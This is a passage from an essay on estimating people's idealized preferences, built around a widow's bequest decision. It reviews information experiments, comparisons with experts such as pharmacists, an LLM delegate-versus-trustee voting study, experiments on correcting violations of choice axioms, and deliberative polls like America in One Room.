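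Even if the effects of information follow a pattern, researchers can't be sure it will continue. Suppose people would leave 10% of their estates to charity with no facts, 14% after five, 17% after ten and 19.25% after fifteen. Each increase is three-quarters of the one before, and if that continues, the share will level off at 26%. The researchers could register this forecast and test it by giving a new group 30 facts. But success would only show that the pattern lasts up to 30 facts of that type. The increases might also be shrinking because the researchers put the most persuasive facts first, and a single later fact could reverse them all. Results on one issue are also no guide to results on another. Kuziemko and colleagues warn that anyone who extrapolated from their estate tax result to other policies would have badly overestimated the effects of information.

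The facts that matter most to Ana may be ones that no other participant could learn, such as what her daughter's care will cost or whether her son still counts on the house. An experiment could be partly personalized by giving a random half of parents an estimate of their own child's future care costs, as the inequality survey showed people their own place in the income distribution. But the average effect would then combine the responses of parents who learned that care would cost very little with those of parents who learned that it would take everything they had.

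## Comparisons with better-informed people

Researchers can estimate how people's preferences would change if they knew more by comparing those preferences with those of similar but better-informed people. Pharmacists, for example, know what is in a packet of aspirin, and some voters have followed politics for decades. Such experience can teach people more than an experimenter's handout, and this method doesn't require participants to learn anything.

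### Imputing informed opinions

The usual method starts with a survey that records people's opinions, their background and how much they know. Researchers fit an equation that predicts opinions from knowledge and background. They then set everyone's knowledge score to the top of the scale, leave their background unchanged, and use the equation to predict their opinions. These predictions are called imputed informed opinions.

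Suppose researchers ask widows whether they would leave anything to charity, and test what they know about charities, inheritance law and the cost of care. K is a widow's score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and D is 1 if she has a disabled child and 0 if not. The fitted equation is

probability of yes = 0.30 + 0.40K + 0.10D − 0.50(K × D)

Ana has a disabled child and scores 0.3, so her probability is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.10 − 0.15 = 37%. With K raised to 1 it is 30%. For a widow with the same score and no disabled child, it rises from 42% to 70%. The last term in the equation is what allows knowledge to push the two women in opposite directions. (In practice researchers usually fit a curve, so that no probability can fall below 0 or rise above 1.)

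If 30% of the widows have a disabled child and all of them score 0.3, support in the whole group would rise from 40.5% to 58%, or 17.5 points. The average widow's probability would change by 21.7 points, which is larger because some probabilities would rise and others would fall, partly canceling out in the group total.

Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed Votes*, applied this method to six American presidential elections. Many political scientists thought that voters could make up for their ignorance with shortcuts. Samuel Popkin, for example, had argued that when President Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale without removing the husk, he gave Mexican American voters an easy way to judge how well he knew their culture. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels replies that he has no idea whether those voters would have been right to infer that Ford cared less about their concerns than his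 rival Ronald Reagan did. He preferred to estimate how people would have voted if fully informed.

The average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it was estimated to be if that voter had been informed. Much, but not all, of this difference canceled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better.

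Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, did the same for policy questions in the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. He concluded that surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society because political knowledge is low and unevenly spread. The unevenness matters because errors cancel only if they point in different directions. If poorer people know less about a tax that would benefit them, a survey will understate support for it, and questioning more people won't correct the error.

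"Fully informed" means much less in these studies than it does in Railton's theory. The knowledge quizzes typically ask people to recognize politicians or say which party controls the House of Representatives, while Bartels used a subjective rating of how informed each respondent was. Someone can get the top score without knowing what any policy does. Gilens found that specific facts change opinions in ways that general knowledge scores don't capture, which suggests that raising K to 1 leaves out much of what a person would want to know.

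### Pharmacists, chefs and soda

Headache remedies are a better case because a national brand and a store brand can be physically the same product, and a shopper who knows this has little reason to pay extra. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) found in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* that pharmacists chose the national brand 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer. For staples such as salt and sugar, the share of purchases that went to national brands was 12 percentage points lower for chefs than for nonchefs with similar demographics.

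In an early draft, Bronnenberg and colleagues estimated that if every household's main shopper knew as much as a pharmacist or physician, brands would lose 55% of their share of the headache remedy market and households would spend 15% less on these remedies overall, according to the drug industry trade publication Pink Sheet (2013). When they extended the analysis to 50 categories of health products and 241 of food and drink, they concluded that misinformation and related mistakes explain a sizable share of the extra amount people pay for health brands. These mistakes explain much less of it for most food and drink, where a fully informed shopper can still prefer the brand's taste.

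Soda consumption also depends on taste, as well as on self-control. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, combined household purchase records with a survey of nutrition knowledge and self-control. They used dietitians and nutritionists as the informed benchmark and estimated that the average household would drink roughly a third less soda if it had these experts' knowledge and no self-control problems. This estimate idealizes both people's information and their self-control.

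### Do informed people differ only in what they know?

All of these estimates depend on one assumption. Among people with the same recorded background, the uninformed would want, on average, what the informed already want. In the notation of the information experiments, where Y(1) is a person's answer with the facts,

average of Y(1) among the uninformed = average of Y(1) among the informed

Researchers observe only the right-hand side. In an experiment, random assignment makes the two sides equal apart from chance differences, but people in a survey have decided for themselves what to learn about, and their values probably influenced that decision.

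This can make information appear to have a large effect when it has none. Suppose there are 100 widows, half of them generous. Whatever they know about charities, 80% of the generous widows and 20% of the others would leave something to charity. Half of the generous widows have read about charities, compared with a tenth of the others. The 30 informed widows then consist of 25 generous ones and 5 others, and 21 of them (70%) would leave something to charity, compared with 29 of the 70 uninformed widows (41%). A researcher who didn't know who was generous would wrongly conclude that information raises the share who would give by 29 percentage points.

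Measuring generosity and adding it to the equation would remove the false effect, because researchers would then compare generous widows only with each other, and 80% of both groups would say yes. This is why researchers include background characteristics, and why a comparison with demographically similar nonchefs is more convincing than one with the general public. But age, income and education are easier to record than whatever makes a person curious about malaria.

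Controlling for values can also remove part of the effect of information. If reading about cheap medicines made some of the widows generous, an equation that holds generosity fixed will leave out that part of the effect. A single survey can't show whether the reading or the generosity came first. Following the same people for years would help, provided the researchers had asked about their values before the reading.

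Professional culture is harder to control for, because everyone in the profession shares it. Pharmacists might buy store brands because their colleagues would tease them for buying Bayer, or because they get a staff discount. Bronnenberg and colleagues' results for chefs partly address this problem, because chefs have little in common with pharmacists but also favor store brands in the area they know about. A cultural explanation would have to account for each profession separately. One could also check whether pharmacists buy store-brand salt. If they favored it as strongly as store-brand aspirin, that would suggest they were thrifty rather than acting on their knowledge of aspirin.

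The strongest reason to trust the pharmacists, though, is that anyone can compare the ingredients and confirm that they aren't missing out on a better drug. We have no such check for people who know a lot about charities and give a lot to them. They may give as anyone with the same knowledge would, or they may have been unusual all along.

A simulated adviser could easily make the same mistake as the equation. A language model could learn how informed donors think from text, but much of that text was presumably written by people who cared enough about charity to write about it. If the adviser and the imputed opinions both favored a larger bequest from Ana, they might agree only because both relied too heavily on the views of enthusiasts.

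### A comparison with deliberative polls

One way to test imputed opinions is to inform the same people and then ask for their opinions. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, came close to this by estimating the informed opinions of a single sample twice, once with the regression method and once from a deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after organized briefing and discussion.

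According to both methods, political awareness strongly affected individual preferences across a range of prominent policy areas. Most of these effects canceled out across respondents, so collective opinion usually shifted only modestly, but it shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues. Sturgis describes the two sets of estimates as broadly similar and takes this as some support for both methods.

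Agreement between the poll and the regression is better evidence than agreement between two similar advisers, because the methods have different weaknesses. The poll follows the same people as they change, so its results don't depend on assuming that informed and uninformed people share the same values. The regression involves no discussion, so pressure from other members of a group can't affect it. An error that affected both methods equally would have to come from another source.

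Agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence when the estimated shifts are large. Suppose both methods estimate shifts of one or two points on eight of ten issues and large shifts on the other two. Their estimates for the eight will be similar even if neither method has any merit, and a forecaster who always predicted no change would come close to both. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from the other two issues. Even there, as in the information experiments, agreement on the average shift would not show whether Ana is one of the people whose views shift.

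It is also uncertain whether the people in a deliberative poll changed their minds *because* they learned something. If they did, those who learned most should have changed most. *Measuring Learning in Informative Processes* reports numerical simulations in which the observed gain, each person's quiz score after the event minus their score before it, was only weakly correlated with how much they had really learned. The score after the event tracked true knowledge much better. A researcher who relied on observed gains could therefore find hardly any link between learning and changes of mind even if learning had caused every change.

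### Expert consensus as a proxy

Experts are the best-informed people on many subjects, so another option is to compare a model's idealized predictions directly with what experts agree on. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu et al., 2025) makes this comparison using an old distinction in political theory between delegates, who vote as their constituents would, and trustees, who vote for what they judge to be in their constituents' interest.

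They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional American voters. Four models then voted for each of them on ten contested policies and on five where experts largely agree (carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination), with each policy worded in two opposite ways. As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good each outcome would be for that person in the short and long term. With a weight w on the long term, the value of an outcome is

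U = (1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score

and the trustee votes for the outcome with the higher value. (Another version scored six five-year periods.) One of the voters was Maria, a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. The delegate predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. The trustee scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. Setting the two values equal gives w = 0.5, so the trustee votes yes for her once the long term counts for more than half.

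On average, three of the four models agreed with the experts more often as trustees than as delegates. Agreement on restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, and the failures were mostly on genetically modified food and tariffs. The table shows how often the votes matched the expert position, first for delegates and then for trustees.

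| Proposal (expert position) | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban genetically modified food (no) | 93% → 100% | 99% → 14% | 85% → 63% | 66% → 3% |
| Raise tariffs on most imports (no) | 63% → 99% | 57% → 91% | 60% → 56% | 64% → 3% |
| Keep tariffs low (yes) | 85% → 98% | 80% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 81% → 100% |

As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted for low tariffs every time and for higher tariffs 97% of the time. It was just as contradictory about genetically modified food, voting both to allow it and to ban it. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to produce stable scores. A bias toward whatever is being proposed would explain both results. If they had used only one wording, they might have mistaken the model's consistent support for low tariffs as a sign of good judgment.

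The successes are also hard to interpret. Fulay and colleagues asked each model for its own opinion of every proposal, without any voter in mind. On the expert-consensus proposals, this default opinion matched the experts in 39 of 40 cases, so a trustee that followed it would have scored almost perfectly. Results on the contested policies suggest that the trustees did something like this. Their agreement with the models' defaults rose there too, from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Across the four models, the change was largest for Republican voters, for whom agreement rose from 19% to 62%, while for Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. A more informative test would use questions on which the model's default opinion conflicts with the expert consensus.

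Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that because the voters were fictional, nobody could ask them whether the trustee had understood their interests. Expert agreement doesn't establish what a voter's interests are either. Economists largely agree that free trade benefits a country, but a steelworker who understood all their arguments might still want the tariff that protects his job. Someone might accept that genetically modified food is safe and still object to it for religious reasons.

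Experts could check some of what Ana's adviser tells her, such as what a course of medicine costs or how a bequest would affect her daughter's benefits. But they have no consensus on how much she should give to strangers while her daughter needs care, and the third of her estate depends mostly on that.

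## Whether people correct inconsistent choices when shown them

Ana could be well informed and still want things that conflict, so many idealization procedures require consistency as well as information. Making a few choices consistent is another partial idealization. Researchers can try it in an hour by showing people two of their own choices that conflict with a rule of rational choice and seeing how they respond.

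If people change a choice to fit the rule, that is some evidence that their idealized selves would follow it. If they understand the conflict but keep both choices, an adviser that removes the conflict may be replacing their preferences with more consistent ones.

### The independence axiom

Decision theorists call these rules axioms, and independence is among the most disputed. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets and has to choose between lotteries A and B, and then between C and D.

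| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| B | $0 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| C | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |

Many people choose A, because it is certain, and D, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, as do C and D. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. According to independence, anyone who chooses A should also choose C.

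To put this formally, let p be $1,000 for certain, q a 10-in-11 chance of $5,000, and r any other lottery. Independence requires that if a person prefers p to q, then for any probability λ above zero,

λp + (1 − λ)r is preferred to λq + (1 − λ)r

Here λ is 0.11, and r is $1,000 in the first choice and $0 in the second. Changing r should not affect the decision, so choosing A and D breaks the rule whichever of p and q the person prefers.

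The economist Maurice Allais devised choices of this kind in the early 1950s and thought the common pattern was reasonable. Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice includes a version of the axiom, at first chose the same way. He then changed his mind and wrote, "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error."

Ana could face a similar choice. She might prefer a trust that is certain to cover her daughter's care over one with a 1% chance of failing and a 10% chance of leaving far more money. If her estate were so small that neither trust was likely to be enough, she might prefer the riskier one. Savage would say she had made a mistake. Allais could answer that she values certainty about her daughter's care in itself.

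In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices like those in the table and had them read arguments for and against what they had chosen. Few changed their answers, and many kept violating the axiom. Humphrey and Kruse have since run two larger studies of the same question, and Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) note in *Reconsidering mistakes* that the violations persisted there too. The arguments still had an effect. In one of the studies, about as many people gave up the axiom after reading the case against it as adopted it after reading the case for it.

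### Choosing a rule before breaking it

An experimenter who explains an axiom to people may embarrass them into obeying it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* by letting participants advise themselves. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages.

Participants first chose rules. Each rule appeared on screen as a diagram, with colored circles standing for unknown lotteries, and participants decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or make it themselves. This decision could affect their pay. The rules included six standard axioms and the opposite of each. For example, the opposite of transitivity selects C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Nobody has a good reason to want these opposite rules, so they serve as controls that measure how many people accept any rule the experimenter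 offers.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which Nielsen and Rehbeck had included because people often break the axioms on them. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had chosen and their lottery choices. They could change those choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

| Rule | Chose the rule | Chose its opposite | Conflicts left alone | Rule dropped | Lotteries changed to fit |
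|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you didn't pick shouldn't change your pick | 83% | 12% | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose A over C | 83% | 11% | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Consistency: choose the same way each time you face the same pair | 85% | 5% | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Dominance: choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 9% | 49% | 21% | 29% |
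| Independence | 83% | 14% | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Branch independence: changing a part that two lotteries share shouldn't change your choice | 82% | 15% | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| All six axioms | about 85% | 11% | 37% | 13% | 47% |

The last three columns cover conflicts with the standard axioms, and the few remaining conflicts ended in some other way. (The change from A and B to C and D is the kind that branch independence covers. It follows from independence, but Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the two separately.)

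When people resolved a conflict, they changed their lottery choices in 79% of cases and dropped the rule in the rest. With the control rules, they changed their choices in only 36% of cases. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms can be mistakes by people's own standards, though they don't claim that all of them are.

Participants also changed their lotteries to fit a control rule in 20% of conflicts with one. Some of the 47% for the real axioms may therefore reflect a willingness to follow a rule because it is on the screen. That willingness probably doesn't explain all of the 47%, because people who had chosen both an axiom and its opposite changed their lotteries in 40% of conflicts with the axiom and 19% of conflicts with the opposite.

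Leaving a conflict alone also doesn't prove that someone rejects the rule, since they may have been tired. In a version of the experiment where it cost participants $1 to make their own choice, they left 33% of conflicts alone at their first chance to revise and 65% at their last.

People who had chosen an axiom broke it in 30% of the relevant lottery choices, and people who had not chosen it broke it in 24%, a difference that chance could explain. If Ana tells her adviser that she wants her choices to follow an axiom, the adviser can't infer that they already do.

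The evidence for independence is weak. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people. When participants' lottery choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time, the same rate as for its opposite. People who scored below average on a test of questions with tempting wrong answers were more likely to change their choices than to drop independence (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). If careful thinking led people to accept independence, we would expect the higher scorers to favor it more, although Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that a correlation like this is hard to interpret.

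### One axiom at a time

Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the laboratory data so that people with many conflicts no longer counted more than others, and looked at each axiom separately. People were significantly more likely to change their lotteries for the real rule than for its opposite on only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

For some of the other axioms, there was too little data to tell. Few people chose the opposite of consistency, so that axiom produced only seven conflicts, too few to reliably detect a real difference. The lack of a difference for independence is more credible because the much larger online sample didn't show one either.

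Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. The average participant who had broken the rule changed their lotteries to fit it in 21% of conflicts, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect is real, but most of these violations remained. About half of participants (51%) agreed to let the opposite rule choose for them, which suggests that many did not understand that rule or were not paying attention.

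Bayle and colleagues suggest that people leave some violations of independence, branch independence and dominance uncorrected because these rules involve combining lotteries, which makes them harder to apply, so people may not see what they did wrong. But they also describe violations of independence as a rejection of the axiom. If Ana merely finds the rule hard to follow, she might welcome an adviser that applies it for her, but if she understands the rule and rejects it, the adviser should leave her choices alone.

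The violations people correct may also be the least interesting. In two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity, one lottery was clearly better than the others, so anyone who broke the rule had probably made a careless mistake. An adviser can usefully fix such mistakes, but that is closer to proofreading than to working out what Ana would value on reflection.

### How the procedure changes the answer

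Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed several features of Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure and got nearly the opposite result. (Herweg and colleagues circulated an earlier version in 2024.) They left out the control rules, which might have made the real axioms look good by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Participants reviewed all their choices related to an axiom together, including those that fit it. The lotteries also appeared in a format that made reasons for breaking an axiom easier to see, as in this example:

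| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%, so dominance favors the first. In the last column, though, someone who chose the first lottery gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30. A person who hates regret might choose the second to avoid this.

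In this experiment, with 237 participants in Bonn, support for the axioms ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person finally endorsed the axiom and changed their lotteries to fit it, and as intentional if the person finally rejected the axiom and still broke it. By this definition, about 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, a conference abstract, reports similarly weak support for the axioms, but it appears to describe the same experiment, so it adds no independent evidence.

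Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from which participants each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their choices only if they had chosen a rule and then broken it. This leaves out people who rejected the rule from the start, the ones who might break it on purpose. When Herweg and colleagues excluded these people from their own data, the share of intentional violations fell by around 30 percentage points for every axiom, including from 45% to 13% for dominance and from 91% to 63% for branch independence.

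However, the way Herweg and colleagues count violations has its own bias. Suppose someone breaks an axiom and then, out of boredom, changes nothing when given the chance. The researchers classify the violation as intentional if the person declined the axiom at the start, and as unclear if the person endorsed it. Inaction can therefore add to the count of intentional violations but never to the count of mistakes. Declining an axiom also doesn't always mean rejecting it, since some people who agree with a rule still like to make their own choices.

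Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, the format that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used. None of them violated dominance, whereas 52% of the original participants had done so at least once. But for the other three axioms, the share of classifiable violations that were intentional was still high, at 71% to 87%, so the format doesn't explain why so many people kept their inconsistent choices.

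Herweg and colleagues did not separately test the effect of removing the control rules, changing the label or reviewing choices together. These changes and the different lotteries may explain some of the remaining gap.

### Looking for mistakes without asking for revisions

Perhaps researchers could tell whether a violation is a mistake without relying on revisions. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information as the person, fully knew the person's aims and optimized perfectly would choose differently. That planner is close to what Ana wants her adviser to be.

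They compared three ways of detecting improvable choices, using experiments with more than 4,000 people. One pattern they studied is the common ratio effect, which is related to Allais's example. A person shows this effect if they prefer $1,000 for certain to a 10-in-11 chance of $5,000, but choose D over C in the table of tickets.

Checking whether people had misunderstood the options did not identify the effect as a mistake. Asking people how confident they were suggested that the absence of the effect was the mistake, but low confidence was an unreliable guide because people often reported it when they were nearly indifferent or merely unsure that they would be lucky. The third method looks for the same pattern in similar tasks that involve no risk and have a right answer. It classified the effect as a mistake, but the pattern largely disappeared from the riskless tasks once Bernheim and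 colleagues focused on people who understood that no risk was involved. The researchers therefore have no independent test that could settle whether the people who kept their violations were right to do so.

### Inconsistencies that reflection does not reveal

In all these experiments, someone pointed out the conflict. People who reflect on their own may never notice it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers and other academics moral dilemmas in different orders. Some were trolley problems, in which saving several people means killing one. In another, participants chose between responses to a disease, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost.

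The order and the description both affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as they affected those of the other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider different versions and descriptions of the case did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

Each philosopher saw the dilemmas in only one order, so nobody could compare their answers with the ones they would have given in another order. Seeing that comparison might have helped them correct for order effects. But the result makes it doubtful that the instruction to "reflect for as long as you like" would remove order effects from Ana's preferences.

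### What an adviser should do with a conflict

Even if Ana accepts the axiom, consistency alone doesn't determine how to repair her choices, as with Francene's circle of vacation cities. An adviser could automatically find the consistent set closest to her actual choices and base its recommendation on that. But if Ana chose A and D, she could satisfy independence by changing either one, and the two repairs are equally close to her original choices. Changing A to B would make her choices riskier, and changing D to C would make them more cautious. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design their experiment to test whether revisions make people more or less cautious, so the adviser can't use even their most favorable results to choose between the repairs.

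Whether an adviser should repair inconsistent choices at all depends on which experiment the adviser follows. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people changed their lottery choices to fit branch independence in 55% of only 22 conflicts. In Herweg and colleagues' experiment, 91% of the classifiable violations of the same axiom were intentional. The phrase "what Ana would want if she were consistent" doesn't specify how someone would show her the conflict, what arguments she would hear or whether she could keep both choices, and those details seem to affect the answer.

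Researchers can at least test whether an adviser can predict how people respond. As in the information experiments, they could register and score its predictions of whether each participant will change a lottery choice, and which one, or drop the rule. They could also randomly assign people to different ways of presenting the conflict. An adviser that predicted the same revisions under every procedure would probably do badly. One that predicted the differences correctly would understand people better, but it would still have to decide which procedure should count for Ana. These experiments lasted only an hour or two, so they can't show whether people would stand by their revisions later.

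If a conflict is important, like the one between Ana's two choices of trust, the adviser could show her both choices, explain each possible repair, and give her both Allais's argument and Savage's. If she understood all this and still kept both choices, the adviser should report that she has not resolved the conflict, and should not base its estimate of her bequest on a repair she declined.

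## What people conclude after organized deliberation

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of the public before and after several days of deliberation, during which participants receive balanced briefing materials, take part in moderated discussions and can question experts. In the experiments on consistency, by comparison, each person worked alone at a screen for an hour or two. Deliberative polling is probably the closest to long reflection of the partial idealizations that researchers have tried on ordinary people.

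### How a deliberative poll works

The organizers survey a random sample before anyone has seen any materials. They then invite people to an event, usually over a weekend, and give them a briefing with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the issue checks the briefing for balance and accuracy.

At the event, the organizers randomly divide participants into small groups. A trained moderator leads each group through the arguments without hinting at their own views, and the group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. At the end, participants answer the original questions again in a confidential questionnaire. There is no show of hands, and the groups don't have to reach a consensus. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussion.

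The political scientists James Fishkin and Robert Luskin, who have run many deliberative polls, make an explicitly counterfactual claim for them. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, which they wrote with Farrar and other colleagues, explains that an ordinary poll measures the opinions people hold, while a deliberative poll measures the opinions they would hold if they knew and thought more. The results give a glimpse of what the whole public would think "if it deliberated to the same degree."

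If the idealization procedure I is a weekend of organized deliberation, the participants have already gone through it, and researchers only have to generalize from them to everyone else. This takes some care because many people decline the invitation. In the poll that Farrar and colleagues studied, 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed attended, and they were somewhat better educated than the rest.

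A bolder claim is that the weekend moves people toward what they would think with unlimited information and reflection. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, call this a person's full-consideration attitude, which is an idealized preference under another name. They write it as A\* and measure how appropriate an actual attitude A is by its distance from A\*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

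appropriateness = 1 − |A − A\*|

Suppose Ana's support for a charitable bequest rises from 0.3 to 0.5 over a weekend of deliberation. If A\* is 0.7, the appropriateness of her attitude rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If A\* is 0.1, it falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows A\*, so a poll can measure the movement but not whether it was in the right direction.

### America in One Room

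In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group of 844. Both groups rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). The parties were extremely polarized on 26 of these, with majorities on opposite sides and at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. Some ratings of these 26 proposals changed.

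| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

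The control group hardly changed. Democrats who turned against the economic proposals worried about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different costs.

The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. People who had started at 0 or 10 moved inward on all 26, though they had no room to move outward. But the gap between the two extremes shrank significantly more than it did in the control group, so the limits of the scale don't explain the whole change.

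Opinion on repealing the estate tax barely moved in either party, although a few facts about the tax had changed many minds in the experiments by Kuziemko and colleagues. One likely reason is that participants had the most important fact before they arrived, because the Dallas question included the detail that the tax applied only to individuals worth at least $11 million.

Ten months later, researchers asked about the 26 proposals again. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), by Fishkin and others, combines the participants' answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

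| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the changes in views on immigration, foreign policy and the economy had disappeared. Views on health care remained the same as at the end of the weekend, but once the researchers adjusted for changes in the control group, there seemed to be no lasting effects on policy views.

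Fishkin and his coauthors are not troubled by this. They expect memories to fade and people to return to their usual friends and media, and they say the poll was meant to find out what the public thinks while the arguments are fresh. That answer is reasonable for a government that wants advice on a decision this month, but less satisfying for Ana, who could favor a bequest on Sunday evening and oppose it again by the following summer. The cause could be forgetting or second thoughts, as with the fading effect of the estate tax facts. To help tell which, researchers could give participants the same briefing again after ten months, without the discussion. If people returned to their positions from the end of the weekend, forgetting would be the likely explanation.

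A year after the weekend, participants planned to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers fitted a model that predicted the control group's votes from demographics and initial opinions, including opinions about the two candidates. The model underestimated support for Biden among participants whose policy views had started slightly left of center. The researchers attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". But participants had agreed to spend a weekend in Dallas, while the control group only had to fill in questionnaires, so the two groups may have differed in ways the model didn't account for. And if the effect is real, it is odd that it outlasted most of the changes in policy views that one would expect to have caused it.

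### Separating discussion from everything else

People who take part in a deliberative poll accept an invitation, read a briefing, talk to friends about the coming event, meet strangers and question experts. Any of these could change their minds. Farrar and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the organized sessions in a 2002 poll around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed whether to expand, maintain or end passenger service at the local airport, and whether towns should share property-tax revenue from new businesses.

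Eight randomly chosen small groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and another eight did the reverse. Participants answered the questionnaire when recruited, after the morning session and at the end of the weekend. By midday on Saturday, everyone had received the briefing on both issues, traveled to the event and met their group, but each person had been through a session on only one issue. Comparing the two sets of groups at that point measures the effect of the session itself.

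J-PAL's summary *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports that people who had just discussed revenue sharing changed their opinions on it dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it did not change theirs at all. Discussing the airport had a smaller effect. People had probably done much of their thinking about the airport already, since the region's most popular newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

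Other polls fit this explanation loosely. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), the published version, reports in a note that average opinion moved less in polls where participants knew more beforehand, with a correlation of −0.61 across seven polls. With so few polls, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, deliberation should change Ana's views about malaria more than her views about her children, whom she has been thinking about for decades.

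The New Haven experiment can't show whether the small-group discussion or the panel of experts and advocates changed people's minds, because each session included both. People who received a briefing may also not have read it. Fishkin and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment, along with related work from Tanzania, as evidence that information alone changes little. In Tanzania, nearly 400 people from across the country spent two days discussing what to do about natural gas (3ie, 2019).

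This seems to conflict with the large effects that information had on support for the estate tax, but the two results are compatible if the type of information matters. A single fact that contradicts people's assumptions moves them in one direction, whereas a balanced briefing gives them reasons to move either way, and they may not weigh those reasons until someone asks them to.

### Would another group reach the same conclusion?

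If deliberation reveals what people would think on reflection, separate groups from the same public should reach roughly the same conclusions. The New Haven poll was a small test of this. Its sample was split into two halves of eight groups each, which discussed the topics in opposite orders. When the poll began, the revenue-sharing option that could beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote was for the state to offer towns incentives. In both halves, a voluntary agreement between towns replaced it as the winner while that half was discussing revenue sharing.

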